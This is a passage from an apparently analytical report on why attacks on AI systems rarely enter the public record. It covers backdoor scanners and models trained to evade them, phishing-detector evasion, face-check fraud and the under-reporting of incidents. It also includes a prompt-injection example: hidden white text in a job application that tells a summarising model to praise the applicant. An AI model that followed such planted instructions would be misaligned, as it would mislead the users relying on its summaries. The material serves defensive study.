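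In the VirusTotal case, the samples behind the surge in ransomware reports were between 74% and 98% similar in their code, and all had the same compile time, the timestamp recorded when a program is built. Further investigation led McAfee's researchers to a tool that automatically rewrites programs into many variants. They were alerted by the surge, not because any model trained on the samples had failed. But 250 documents among 155 million would not produce a noticeable surge.

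### What backdoor scanners can find

Defenders can also search a finished model for signs of a backdoor, and several recent methods do this well under test conditions. Microsoft's scanner exploits the tendency of many language models to memorise parts of their training data. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of that data, then checks whether any phrase in them acts like a trigger. A trigger tends to dominate the model's attention and make its output much more predictable. Variations of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not need to recover the exact phrase. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%, with no false alarms.

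Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and acknowledges several limits. The scanner needs access to the model's files, so a customer who uses a model only through an online service cannot run it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The output varies when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with such backdoors.

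Triggers that consist of a topic or style are also difficult to detect because the model may rarely reveal them in the text it generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. To test whether the model would leak its poisoned training data, the researchers had it generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

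Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a way to look for backdoors without running the suspect model on any text. A script compares the model's weights before and after fine-tuning and lists the words that the changes affect most. A language model then reads this list, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and looks for anything suspicious. The test backdoors altered web requests in code written by a model with 270 million parameters, and the detection rate depended heavily on the kind of alteration.

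| What the backdoor did | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|
| Changed the ending of the web address to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Changed the ending to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Substituted a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Added an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Changed one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Changed the ending to .invalid, through a small add-on to the model (a LoRA adapter) | 0 of 48 |

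The method never found the one-character change, which is also the one a programmer would be most likely to overlook. For the main backdoor, running the model worked better than inspecting its weights. When Bulut gave the reviewing model a comparison of outputs on six example tasks, it found 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 with adapters.

The weight-based method wrongly flagged seven of 320 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Even this rate could be a problem if backdoors are rare. If a company checked 10,000 models, ten of which contained the main backdoor, at Bulut's rates it would find eight or nine of the ten and raise about 219 false alarms. It would have to investigate more than 25 clean models for every backdoored one it found. Many studies also include too few clean models to measure the false-alarm rate well. In a follow-up with a larger model, Bulut had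 no false alarms among 27 clean models, but a method that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would get the same result about 6% of the time.

Attackers can also adapt to a known scanner. Khilar's own method, which searches the weights for signs of the trigger itself, correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained models to evade the method, as an attacker who knew about it could. The method failed on all of these models, while their backdoors still worked every time and their accuracy on normal questions did not fall. Neither Bulut nor Microsoft reports testing a scanner against a model trained specifically to defeat it. Differences in how clean models are trained can also cause errors. An early version of Khilar's method flagged two of six clean models that had a different training recipe, although a correction removed both false alarms.

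The longest series of tests comes from TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency began in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found that weight analysis was fast but became much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the misbehaviour, was arguably the most successful approach but needed far more computation.

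Most of the TrojAI tests used backdoors that worked reliably. In one round with language models, four detectors separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and was close to random guessing in the worst case. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, less reliable triggers reduced performance only slightly. But an attacker whose trigger will reach a model many times can use one that often fails, and published detection rates may overstate how often detectors would find such backdoors.

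Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by accident. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows include grass. A scanner that finds such a weakness has found a real problem but not an attack.

### What provenance checks can find

Checking records of where data came from can reveal some tampering before anyone trains a model. Carlini and colleagues recommended that datasets include a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, for each image. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper did not include hashes, and most of the download programs for two older datasets did not check the hashes that were available.

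A hash check detects almost every later change to a file, but most changes are harmless. Websites routinely resize and compress their images, for example. A strict check would have rejected all 183 million changed images in LAION-400M, about 45% of the dataset. Developers must therefore either discard much of their data or accept changes they cannot inspect individually.

Verifying where a finished model came from is harder still. Huynh and Hardouin point out that even a developer who publishes the data and code cannot easily prove that this data and code produced a particular set of weights. Small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to repeat the training exactly, and for large models a second run would often cost too much. The difficulty is real, although Huynh and Hardouin were promoting their company's product for certifying models. A hash can confirm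 that a customer received the file the developer released, but it will also match if someone poisoned the model before its release.

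## Why successful evasion leaves little trace

An evasion attack takes place in a moment, on a system that keeps logs, but it can be as hard to find afterwards as poisoning, where the damage may come months later and somewhere else. For example, when a program that scans email attachments for malware blocks a file, it records an alarm that someone can investigate. If an attacker alters a malicious file so that the program lets it through, the program logs the file as harmless. The entry looks like the thousands around it because it is based on the same judgement that the attacker defeated.

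A detector's alarms therefore come from attackers who failed, and its doubtful scores come from some who nearly failed. The logs also contain the successful attacks, but with the wrong label. In the formula from the first section, the detection probability d_k can be close to one for failed evasion attempts and close to zero for successful ones. To find a successful attack, the defender needs information from outside the detector, such as a second detector that classifies the input differently, a later loss that somebody traces back to the attack, or independent knowledge of what the input really was (ground truth).

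### One month of a phishing detector's logs

The phishing pages among the ATLAS incidents come from a study of such logs. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) first looked for real evasion attacks in the AI Incident Database. It held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, but searches returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a leading security company whether its analysts ever came across such attacks.

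The company runs a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that criminals use to steal passwords. The detector scores how likely a page is to be phishing by combining several image classifiers, each with its own task, such as identifying logos, comparing the page's appearance with that of known sites, or finding input forms. It blocks or allows pages automatically based on the score and sends those with uncertain scores to human analysts, whose verdicts help improve the detector.

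Apruzzese and colleagues studied only July 2022 and the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most often. That month the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers searched the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 screenshots. The detector had marked the discarded pages as uncertain for other reasons, such as a new logo or the changing backgrounds typical of Netflix. The researchers counted the following tricks among the 100 candidates.

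| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo image | 13 |
| Different logo image | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name, and one page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking make it harder for software to read the text in an image, and phishers have used such methods for decades.

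None of this seems to require computing the model's gradient, the technique that dominates the research literature. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each part of the input would change the output, so an attacker can use it to find the most effective changes.

### What the hundred pages can show

The pages are good evidence that criminals alter images to get past a commercial detector, and that crude alterations can make its verdict uncertain. They are much weaker evidence of how sophisticated attackers are in general, because they were selected using the detector's own score.

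Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe this selection in a similar detector at a company they call Sigma. The detector scores each page by how closely it resembles a known brand's site without being that site. It treats high-scoring pages as phishing, passes low-scoring pages as benign, and sends only those in the middle band to the analysts. A page that fooled this detector completely would get a low score and never reach the analysts.

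Skilled people can achieve low scores. Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked in a browser, to make each of seven detectors give a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. One of these teams was a single person, who made their first submission on day 5 and their last on day 12.

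The contestants had an advantage because they could see the scores. A phisher who wanted feedback from the company's detector would have to subscribe to its product, open the fake page and wait to see whether it ended up on a blocklist. Complete evasion is therefore harder in practice than in the competition. But any phishing pages that completely evaded the detector in July 2022 would be missing from the 9,174.

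The researchers also chose their 100 pages by eye, which favours tricks that people can see. If a phisher had changed a logo's pixels imperceptibly, the screenshot would have looked like an ordinary copy of the brand's page. Reviewers might have wondered why such a good copy had confused the detector, but they could not have seen the cause. Even when a change is visible, reviewers cannot tell from it how the attacker arrived at it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they could be certain only by asking the attacker, although they find it sensible to conclude that phishers choose the cheaper methods. On whether real attackers compute gradients, their slides for a 2023 conference talk state, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

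Later papers have treated the size of the queue as a count of successful evasions. Draganovic and colleagues cite the study for more than 9,000 "evasions" in a month, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) cites it for more than 9,000 false negatives, meaning phishing pages that the detector missed. This is partly justified because pages in the middle band did reach users at Sigma. But the study's researchers found only 100 possible adversarial examples in the half of the queue they reviewed, and the queue excludes every phishing page that received a low score. The true number of successful evasions could therefore be far below or above 9,174.

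### What a second detector adds

Suppose 300 attacks pass a first detector in a month, and a second detector examines everything the first one let through. The second catches 240 of them, which analysts can study, while the other 60 remain unknown. If the second detector missed attacks purely by chance, the 60 would resemble the 240, and the analysts would lose little except an accurate total. But attacks usually pass a detector for a reason. Suppose 200 of the 300 are crude and 100 are subtle, and the second detector catches 95% of the crude ones and half of the subtle ones.

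| Kind of attack | Pass the first detector | Second detector catches | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Subtle | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 240 | 60 |

Subtle attacks make up a third of the 300, about a fifth of those that analysts can study, and five-sixths of those that go undetected. The difference could be even greater. If the second detector caught all of 240 crude attacks and none of 60 subtle ones, it would still catch 80% overall, and the analysts would conclude that subtle attacks did not occur. In practice, they would have only the 240 detected cases and would not know that there were 300 attacks or that the detector caught 80% of them.

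Two detectors often miss the same attacks because they rely on the same signals. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's defences against spam. The first three check for automated actions, illegitimate access and abnormal activity, and only the fourth checks the content of a post. A spammer who posts rarely and carefully imitates an ordinary user may pass the first three because the account's behaviour looks ordinary. Apruzzese and colleagues expect such spammers to be uncommon, since one spam post earns very little. This is reasonable for spammers who want money, but it would not apply to someone for whom a single successful post was worth a great deal.

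*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) describes 35 messages in which attackers had placed stray characters before the web address inside a QR code. Phone cameras ignored the extra characters and offered to open the malicious page. When the researchers tested three leading email security products in April 2024, two failed to find the link and classified the messages as benign. A company that used those two products together would still have missed the messages.

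In that study, the second detector was the staff of five companies, who together receive more than 60 million emails a month. Commercial filters remove about 17%. Employees report roughly 14,000 of the delivered messages each month, and experts confirm about 500 of these as malicious. The filters are proprietary, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with machine learning, but the selection works the same way. The study covers only messages that got past the filters but were recognized by recipients. Nobody knows how many malicious messages went unreported among the roughly 50 million delivered each month.

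Of the 1,551 reported messages that led to a working fake login page, 1,137 (73%) led to a copy of one of the companies' own login pages. Boulila and colleagues offer two explanations. Attackers may tailor such messages carefully enough to get past the filters, or employees may be better at spotting a fake of a page they know. If the second explanation is right, the 73% partly reflects which fakes employees notice. Both could be true, and the reported messages alone cannot show how much each contributes.

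People also catch some evasive phishing pages but miss others, and a victim who is convinced by a page has no reason to report it. Yuan and colleagues told participants to look for phishing, then showed them pages drawn from the 100 in the phishing study. The participants spotted these pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, so the tricks that worked against the automated detector had made the pages more suspicious to people. Draganovic and colleagues did not mention phishing to their 126 participants, who rated how far they agreed that each page belonged to the brand on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 4 for 18 evasive pages and about 4.5 for the first five, which the researchers had chosen as among the more convincing.

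Defenders can also build the second detector to catch what the first one misses. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages that received extra training on deliberately disguised examples. On real packages, it found only slightly more malicious ones than the same detector without that training, which suggests that attackers made limited use of those disguises and that few packages escaped detection through them. Both versions could still have missed packages with disguises that were absent from the extra training.

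Even a good second detector may find nothing to examine, because many phishing sites show harmless content to automated visitors or first make them pass a test for human users. Boulila and colleagues found one such test, Cloudflare Turnstile, in 74% of the messages that aimed to steal login details. Another 823 of the 5,181 malicious messages led to error pages, although the researchers analysed the messages as soon as experts had confirmed they were malicious. Some of these sites had probably closed, and others may have blocked an unwanted visitor.

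### Two frauds with money to trace

Financial transactions create records outside the control of the deceived AI system. In the Shanghai tax case, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, two people bought high-definition photographs of faces and used an app to turn them into videos in which the faces appeared to nod, blink and open their mouths. Face checks require these movements to confirm that a live person is present. A specially prepared phone then fed the video to the system in place of its camera's feed.

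The group issued fake tax invoices with a total value of 500 million yuan, or about $76.2 million. MITRE gives a similar figure as the loss, but the sum indicates the scale of the fraud better than its proceeds, because an invoice's value is not the same as the money a fraudster collects or the tax a state loses. The Chinese tax authority uses official invoices to track payments and combat tax evasion (The Star, 2021), so each fake invoice entered a system designed for checking. The invoices gave investigators something to count, but MITRE does not explain how the fraud came to light, so it is unclear whether they led to its discovery.

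The ID.me fraud shows even more clearly how little the face check could reveal. Eric Jaklitsch claimed unemployment benefits in California using forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the ATLAS entry, the system then matched his selfie to the photograph on the licence. The match was correct because both pictures showed him. The false information was in the licence, so a log of the face comparisons would have contained a series of genuine matches.

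The benefit payments left records elsewhere. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, Jaklitsch filed at least 180 false claims. California approved dozens of them, and a bank posted debit cards to addresses he controlled, which he used to withdraw cash. The losses came to at least $3.4 million. An internal investigation at ID.me identified him as a possible fraudster, and the company referred the case to federal investigators. The Department of Justice does not explain what first made the company suspicious, so here too the payment records may have helped to establish the extent of the fraud more than its existence.

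That extent grew as the case went on. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* had earlier reported at least 78 false claims and about $900,000 in stolen benefits. Even with a known suspect, the first public count covered fewer than half of the claims that prosecutors later attributed to him. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* reports that ID.me cited the case as an example of how well its systems worked. The company did catch him, but only after its identity check had accepted him many times.

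If Jaklitsch had used the same licences to open 180 accounts on a website that paid him nothing, the face check would have recorded the same matches. But there would have been no missing benefits, no debit cards and no cash withdrawals, and the people whose names he used might never have learned of it. Even small thefts can enter the record. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan, or about $2,200.

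Police sometimes reach the suppliers instead. In Qingdao they broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 fake face videos, which fraudsters used for scams and to register false accounts, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). But the number of times a face check accepted one of these videos could be much lower, or higher if customers used the same video on several services.

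### A missed target looks like an empty scene

Military sensors have no equivalent of a bank statement that would later reveal their errors. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 places, 50 of which contain an enemy vehicle, and its detector finds 40 of the vehicles with no false alarms. The log then lists 960 scenes as empty, including the ten where the detector missed a vehicle. Those ten look the same in the log as the truly empty scenes, whether the enemy used a pattern designed to mislead the model or the vehicles were in deep shade.

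An analyst could recheck a random sample of the 960 supposedly empty scenes. A sample of 100 has about a 67% chance of including at least one of the ten missed vehicles, but the analyst must still spot it. That may be easy if the vehicle has a painted pattern that misleads the model but stands out to a person. If a net hides the vehicle from both, looking at the same photograph again will not help.

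Discovering that a system missed a vehicle can require independent evidence of what was there. Radar might have covered the same place, troops might later find tracks, or the vehicle might open fire. Such evidence arrives late, covers only some places, and is more likely to exist for vehicles that went on to do something noticeable. If a vehicle moved away without incident, the empty scene will probably stay in the log as a correct result. MITRE mentions sensor platforms as possible targets of attack, but none of the 11 incidents in version 5.1.0 involves one. Because there is so little independent evidence to check against, that absence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

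On a test range, the testers know where they parked each vehicle, so they can count every miss and compare painted vehicles with unpainted ones. This is one reason evasion is much easier to document in an exercise than in the field.

### Prompt injections that nobody notices

Some prompt injections leave a visible trace. If hidden instructions make an AI assistant send a confidential file to a stranger, the message may still be in the outbox. An injection that only changes an answer is much harder to notice if the new answer is plausible.

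Suppose a job applicant adds a sentence to their application in white text on a white background, telling any language model to describe them as outstanding. A recruiter asks an assistant to summarise 200 applications and receives a sensible paragraph about each. The summary of this application is too favourable, but it seems plausible because some applicants are outstanding. To discover the problem, the recruiter would have to compare the summary with the application, but they asked for summaries to avoid reading all 200. Even if they opened the application, they would not see the white text. MITRE includes this possibility in its description of the harm attackers can do: "business processes can look fine, but may have been altered" to serve the attacker's goals.

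The user may also never open the document that contains the attacker's instructions. An assistant can read web pages, old emails or code comments and show the user only its conclusion. If the company that runs the assistant stores its answers but not the material it read, an investigator has little evidence to examine, especially if the attacker has since edited the web page.

Where the company does keep the full input, prompt injection is easier to investigate than a missed vehicle, because a program can search the text for instructions. Finding instructions there, or planted on the public web, shows that somebody attempted an injection, but not that a model followed them. To test that, an investigator can run the model several times with the suspicious passage and several times without it, because answers vary between runs. If the favourable judgement appears consistently only when the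 passage is present, the injection probably worked. But somebody has to suspect the passage before running this comparison, and a believable answer gives them no reason to suspect it.

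## Recognising, attributing and disclosing an attack

Suppose a bank notices that its lending model has begun to approve too many bad loans in one region. Somebody may have poisoned the training data, but the bank may also have bought mislabelled records, the local economy may have changed since it trained the model, or a programmer may have mixed up two columns. The bank would see the same rise in defaults in each case. It has detected a problem, but an attack will enter the public record only if somebody works out that the cause was deliberate and says so publicly.

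### Faults that look like attacks

Investigators can look for evidence that one cause would leave behind and the others usually would not.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Why doubt may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The errors go back to one supplier or collection method and benefit nobody | An attacker can work through an ordinary supplier |
| Drift (a change in the world or the inputs since training) | Performance declines gradually, and similar models decline too | An attacker can add bad data gradually |
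| Software bug | The errors begin with an update, and undoing it removes them | An insider may have planted the bug |
| Poisoning | Suspicious examples share an origin, and a model retrained without them behaves normally | Retraining may cost too much, and the original data may be gone |
| Evasion | The misjudged inputs share an odd alteration with no legitimate purpose | Compression, damage or a new design can also alter inputs |

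Accidental faults can be as hard to notice as poisoning. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how, in March 2023, developers using GPT-4 noticed changes in how it followed instructions and in its coding style. OpenAI had not announced an update, and no monitoring system raised an alarm. Posts on developer forums revealed the change after about a week. In another case, a mistake in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, caused some training runs to update the models' weights incorrectly. The usual measures of progress looked normal throughout, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with a published specification. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the mistake, but a similar one would have suited a saboteur.

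Finding a poisoned example doesn't show that it caused the damage. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that the model may not have absorbed the attack, and that proving the exact cause of a model's behaviour may be impossible. They consider poisoning aimed at one subgroup, such as the borrowers in one region, particularly difficult to tell from an innocent cause. Models often do worse on some groups because the training data contains too few examples of them.

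The evidence of intent also depends on the technique. A hidden instruction on a web page for AI assistants to forward the user's emails is almost certainly an attack, but a mislabelled photograph looks the same whether someone mislabelled it deliberately or by mistake. The chance of recognition, a_k, is therefore probably higher for prompt injection than for poisoning, which would widen the gap that detection already creates between them.

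In the VirusTotal case, the technical evidence suggests that the ransomware samples had a common source, but it doesn't show why they were uploaded. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* reports that the samples were all equivalent when investigators compared the text strings inside them. Their compile times were also identical. Somebody testing a tool for disguising malware might have uploaded the same files.

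### Why a careful investigator may recognise nothing

Suppose a company investigates 1,000 anomalies in a year, and attackers caused ten of them while faults caused the rest. The investigators find a cluster of near-identical training examples in six of the attacks. They also find such clusters in about 20 of the faults (2%), because a broken sensor or a copying error can produce them too. An anomaly with a cluster is therefore still more than three times as likely to be a fault as an attack, so an investigator who reports only probable attacks will report none of the ten attacks.

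A second clue would help. Suppose the errors benefit some identifiable person in half of the attacks but in only 5% of the faults, whether or not there is a cluster. If the company reported only the cases with both clues, it would recognise about three of its ten attacks and mistake about one fault for an attack.

Whether investigators recognise an attack depends heavily on how common they believe attacks are. If they take the small number of published poisonings as a sign that poisoning is rare, they will demand stronger evidence before they recognise the next one, and the published number will stay small.

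People can also wrongly blame an attacker for a system fault. Bajaj's cases include Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The Post Office trusted the system's figures and mistook the errors for dishonesty by the sub-postmasters. An AI company that is too ready to suspect an attack could make the same kind of mistake, and its report would add to the record an attack that never took place.

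The conclusion may also depend on who investigates. Bieringer and colleagues describe companies in which the AI team and the security team each expect the other to take responsibility. A data scientist who sees strange outputs may clean the data and retrain the model. This could remove the problem and the evidence without anyone asking whether the problem was caused deliberately.

A security team may recognise an attack but not that it involves AI. An attacker can steal a model by copying its file or by querying it repeatedly. Bieringer and colleagues report that practitioners tend not to distinguish these methods, because the damage is the same. The company could therefore record either kind of theft as an ordinary data breach.

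### Failures that set off no alarm

Bajaj collected 36 AI failures from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and other public sources. In 19 of them (53%), no alarm went off, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. This suggests that organisations often lack automatic warning of serious problems, even when nobody is trying to hide them. Because these cases were failures rather than attacks, the 53% is not an estimate of how many attacks go unnoticed.

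The exact percentage is less reliable. Bajaj assigned the labels. A second person checked 20 of the cases and agreed with every label for the type of failure, but Bajaj reports no similar check of which failures were silent. Five of the 19 silent failures were failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, 14 of 31 cases were silent, or 45%. The dataset also includes Horizon, which was conventional accounting software.

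All 36 failures eventually became public, so the sample leaves out failures that nobody discovered and most of the small failures that set off an alarm and that staff fixed the same day. The share of silent failures among all failures could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

### Questions that stay open

Some facts about an incident cannot be recovered. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains why, based on seven years of experience with incident reporting. A company may never have logged the relevant inputs, or somebody may have destroyed or corrupted the logs. Customers may have changed the system by connecting it to their own data, so that even its developer doesn't know exactly what was running. Paeth and colleagues expect such gaps to remain even where the law requires companies to report.

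They also point out that calling something an AI incident implies that the harm would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently. Calling it an attack also implies that the system would have behaved differently without the attacker. Investigators can sometimes settle this by rerunning the system without the suspicious input, but often they can't if the developer has since replaced the model.

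Paeth and colleagues see no reason to give up on incident reporting, since aviation and cybersecurity have managed with similar uncertainty. One classification scheme used with the AI Incident Database marks each technical detail of a failure as known or potential. By 2024, editors had applied it to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents. ATLAS's incident and exercise labels provide no way to mark such doubt about a case like VirusTotal.

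### Unknown attackers

An attack can become public without anybody having identified the attacker. MITRE lists the actor as unknown in five of the 11 incidents in version 5.1.0 of ATLAS, including VirusTotal and the phishing pages. Recognising an attack requires evidence that somebody acted deliberately, which an investigator can have without knowing who it was.

A known culprit may still make coverage more likely. The prosecution of Eric Jaklitsch for the ID.me fraud produced an official account with names, dates and sums, which journalists and catalogue editors could use. If, for illustration, an attack with a known culprit were three times as likely to enter the catalogue as one without, the five unattributed incidents and six attributed ones in the catalogue would imply about 15 unattributed attacks for every six attributed ones. The true share of unattributed attacks would then be 71%,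 compared with 45% in the catalogue.

Attribution is also harder for attacks on AI than for most other cyberattacks, according to Bieringer and colleagues. A company may adapt a model that a second company trained on data from a third. If the model is compromised, the attacker could have intervened at any of the three, and each company can suspect the others.

This matters most to a planner who wants to know about one adversary, such as a particular country's armed forces. If MITRE named that adversary in none of the six other incidents, it could still have carried out anywhere from none to all of the five unattributed ones. Careful attackers are presumably overrepresented among the unidentified, so a count of attributed cases may reflect which groups make mistakes more than which are most active. A planner who only wants to know whether a technique is in use can count all 11.

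### Reasons to publish or stay silent

The victim of an attack often has more to lose than to gain by announcing it, because customers may leave and regulators may investigate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and concludes that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable often require opposite rules. A company is unlikely to volunteer information to an agency that may fine it for what it reports. The study excludes security incidents, but the victim of an attack has the same reason to fear a fine, particularly if poor security let the attacker in.

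Reporting can work well when people have less to fear. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. More than ten systems contributed reports, so an event that one group failed to report could still be recorded through another. However, these collisions usually leave evidence on the aircraft, and nobody has to establish intent.

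A victim willing to publish an account of an attack on its AI system faces two further problems. Bieringer and colleagues note that a full account may reveal a confidential model or dataset. They also question whether the usual practice of waiting for a fix before publishing can work, because many weaknesses in AI models have no reliable fix. Without a fix, a company that explains how someone fooled its detector may help others repeat the attack.

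Some victims disclose attacks anyway. They may do so because the attack is already public, as when Tay insulted people on Twitter, or because customers need a warning, as when the PyTorch project announced that a malicious package had reached its users. Anonymity also helps victims disclose attacks. Of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared, only the one from Grosse and colleagues used anonymous reports.

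Security researchers usually have an incentive to publicise what they find, because a discovery brings them attention and sometimes customers. Trend Micro announced that MITRE had accepted its study of exposed container registries into ATLAS, and noted that only 31 studies had been accepted since 2020. The company described the case as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE classifies it as an exercise. A reader who saw only the announcement could easily count it as a criminal attack.

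Governments disclose attacks when they want to warn the public or announce a conviction, and may keep quiet while an investigation continues. Armed forces have a stronger reason for secrecy, because admitting that a painted pattern had fooled a sensor would encourage an enemy to keep using it.

### How vendors receive reports

Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI product depend on the vendor's willingness to hear about it. Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors in their study into three groups:

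- 46 vendors tell researchers how to report AI flaws, though some of them accept such reports only through a separate channel without rewards.
- 115 vendors accept security reports but do not mention AI flaws.
- 103 vendors have no channel that the researchers could find (96) or refuse AI reports outright (7).

A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, does not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

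Reporting channels are least common among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. Of these vendors, 68% had none, compared with 8% of model providers. Customers use these platforms to build and train their own models, so someone might find signs of poisoning there.

The acceptance rates in the first section come from small numbers of policies. Adversarial examples were in scope in four of five mentions (80%), model extraction in nine of ten (90%), prompt injection in ten of 14 (71%) and data poisoning in six of seven. The differences between these four are too small to show that vendors prefer reports of one to another. Jailbreaking was in scope in only three of 11 mentions, which seems more likely to reflect real reluctance. Google, for example, explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

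Policies have also changed at different times for different techniques. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but vendors did not explicitly invite reports of such flaws until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did. Asana, which makes project management software, invited reports of prompt injection in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Such changes could increase reports of a technique in a given year even if attackers used it no more often.

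### What reporting laws require

Mengesha and colleagues summarise three laws that require companies to tell authorities about certain incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Duty to publish the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | None |
| California's SB 53 | A small number of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | None |
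| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A small number of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | None |

The two state laws cover only the developers of the most advanced models. Most incidents in ATLAS happened to organisations outside that group, including a tax office, a face recognition company and the maker of a phishing detector.

The EU law covers many more organisations, but it defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Mengesha and colleagues think this definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. It might also exclude an evasion attack that the system's owner stopped in time, or a backdoor that nobody had yet used. Reports about different kinds of system also go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine them.

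Even published reports might contain little information about how an attack worked. Bieringer and colleagues examined the OECD's common format for AI incident reports, which draft standards are building on. Its 29 fields cover information such as who suffered harm and how, but none covers the attacker or the weakness they exploited. A planner could learn from such a report that a model had caused harm without learning that somebody had poisoned it.

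*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), proposes both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Companies would have to disclose severe AI incidents publicly, as US securities rules already require for some cyber incidents. For other incidents, the US standards institute NIST would run a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Insurers would also pool what they learn from policyholders. Most of the AI risk that insurers now carry is in general policies that do not mention AI, so an insurer could pay for damage from an attack on a model and record the payment as an ordinary cyber claim.

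### What editors count as one case

Once an attack is public, an editor has to decide whether it belongs in the catalogue and whether it is new. Paeth and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database has a separate category, "issues", for alleged harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has detected. A dormant backdoor would probably go there, so a count of incidents alone would miss it.

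Editors also have to decide how to count repeated attacks. Paeth and colleagues recommend linking incidents that have the same cause, involve the same system and do similar harm, and the database's editors have proposed treating them as variants of one incident. If an attacker used one prompt injection against 1,000 users of the same assistant, the catalogue might show a single incident with variants. ATLAS has one entry for the ID.me fraud, although Jaklitsch filed at least 180 false claims. Grouping attacks is a sensible way to show what kinds exist, but it hides how often each kind happens.

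News coverage can also inflate the number of recorded incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These cases weren't attacks, but repeated coverage of an attack technique could inflate the count in the same way.

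Someone must also decide which technique each entry illustrates. MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, and MIT warns that the reports vary in quality and detail. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between people classifying the same incidents but did not eliminate it.

### How a surge of interest raises the count

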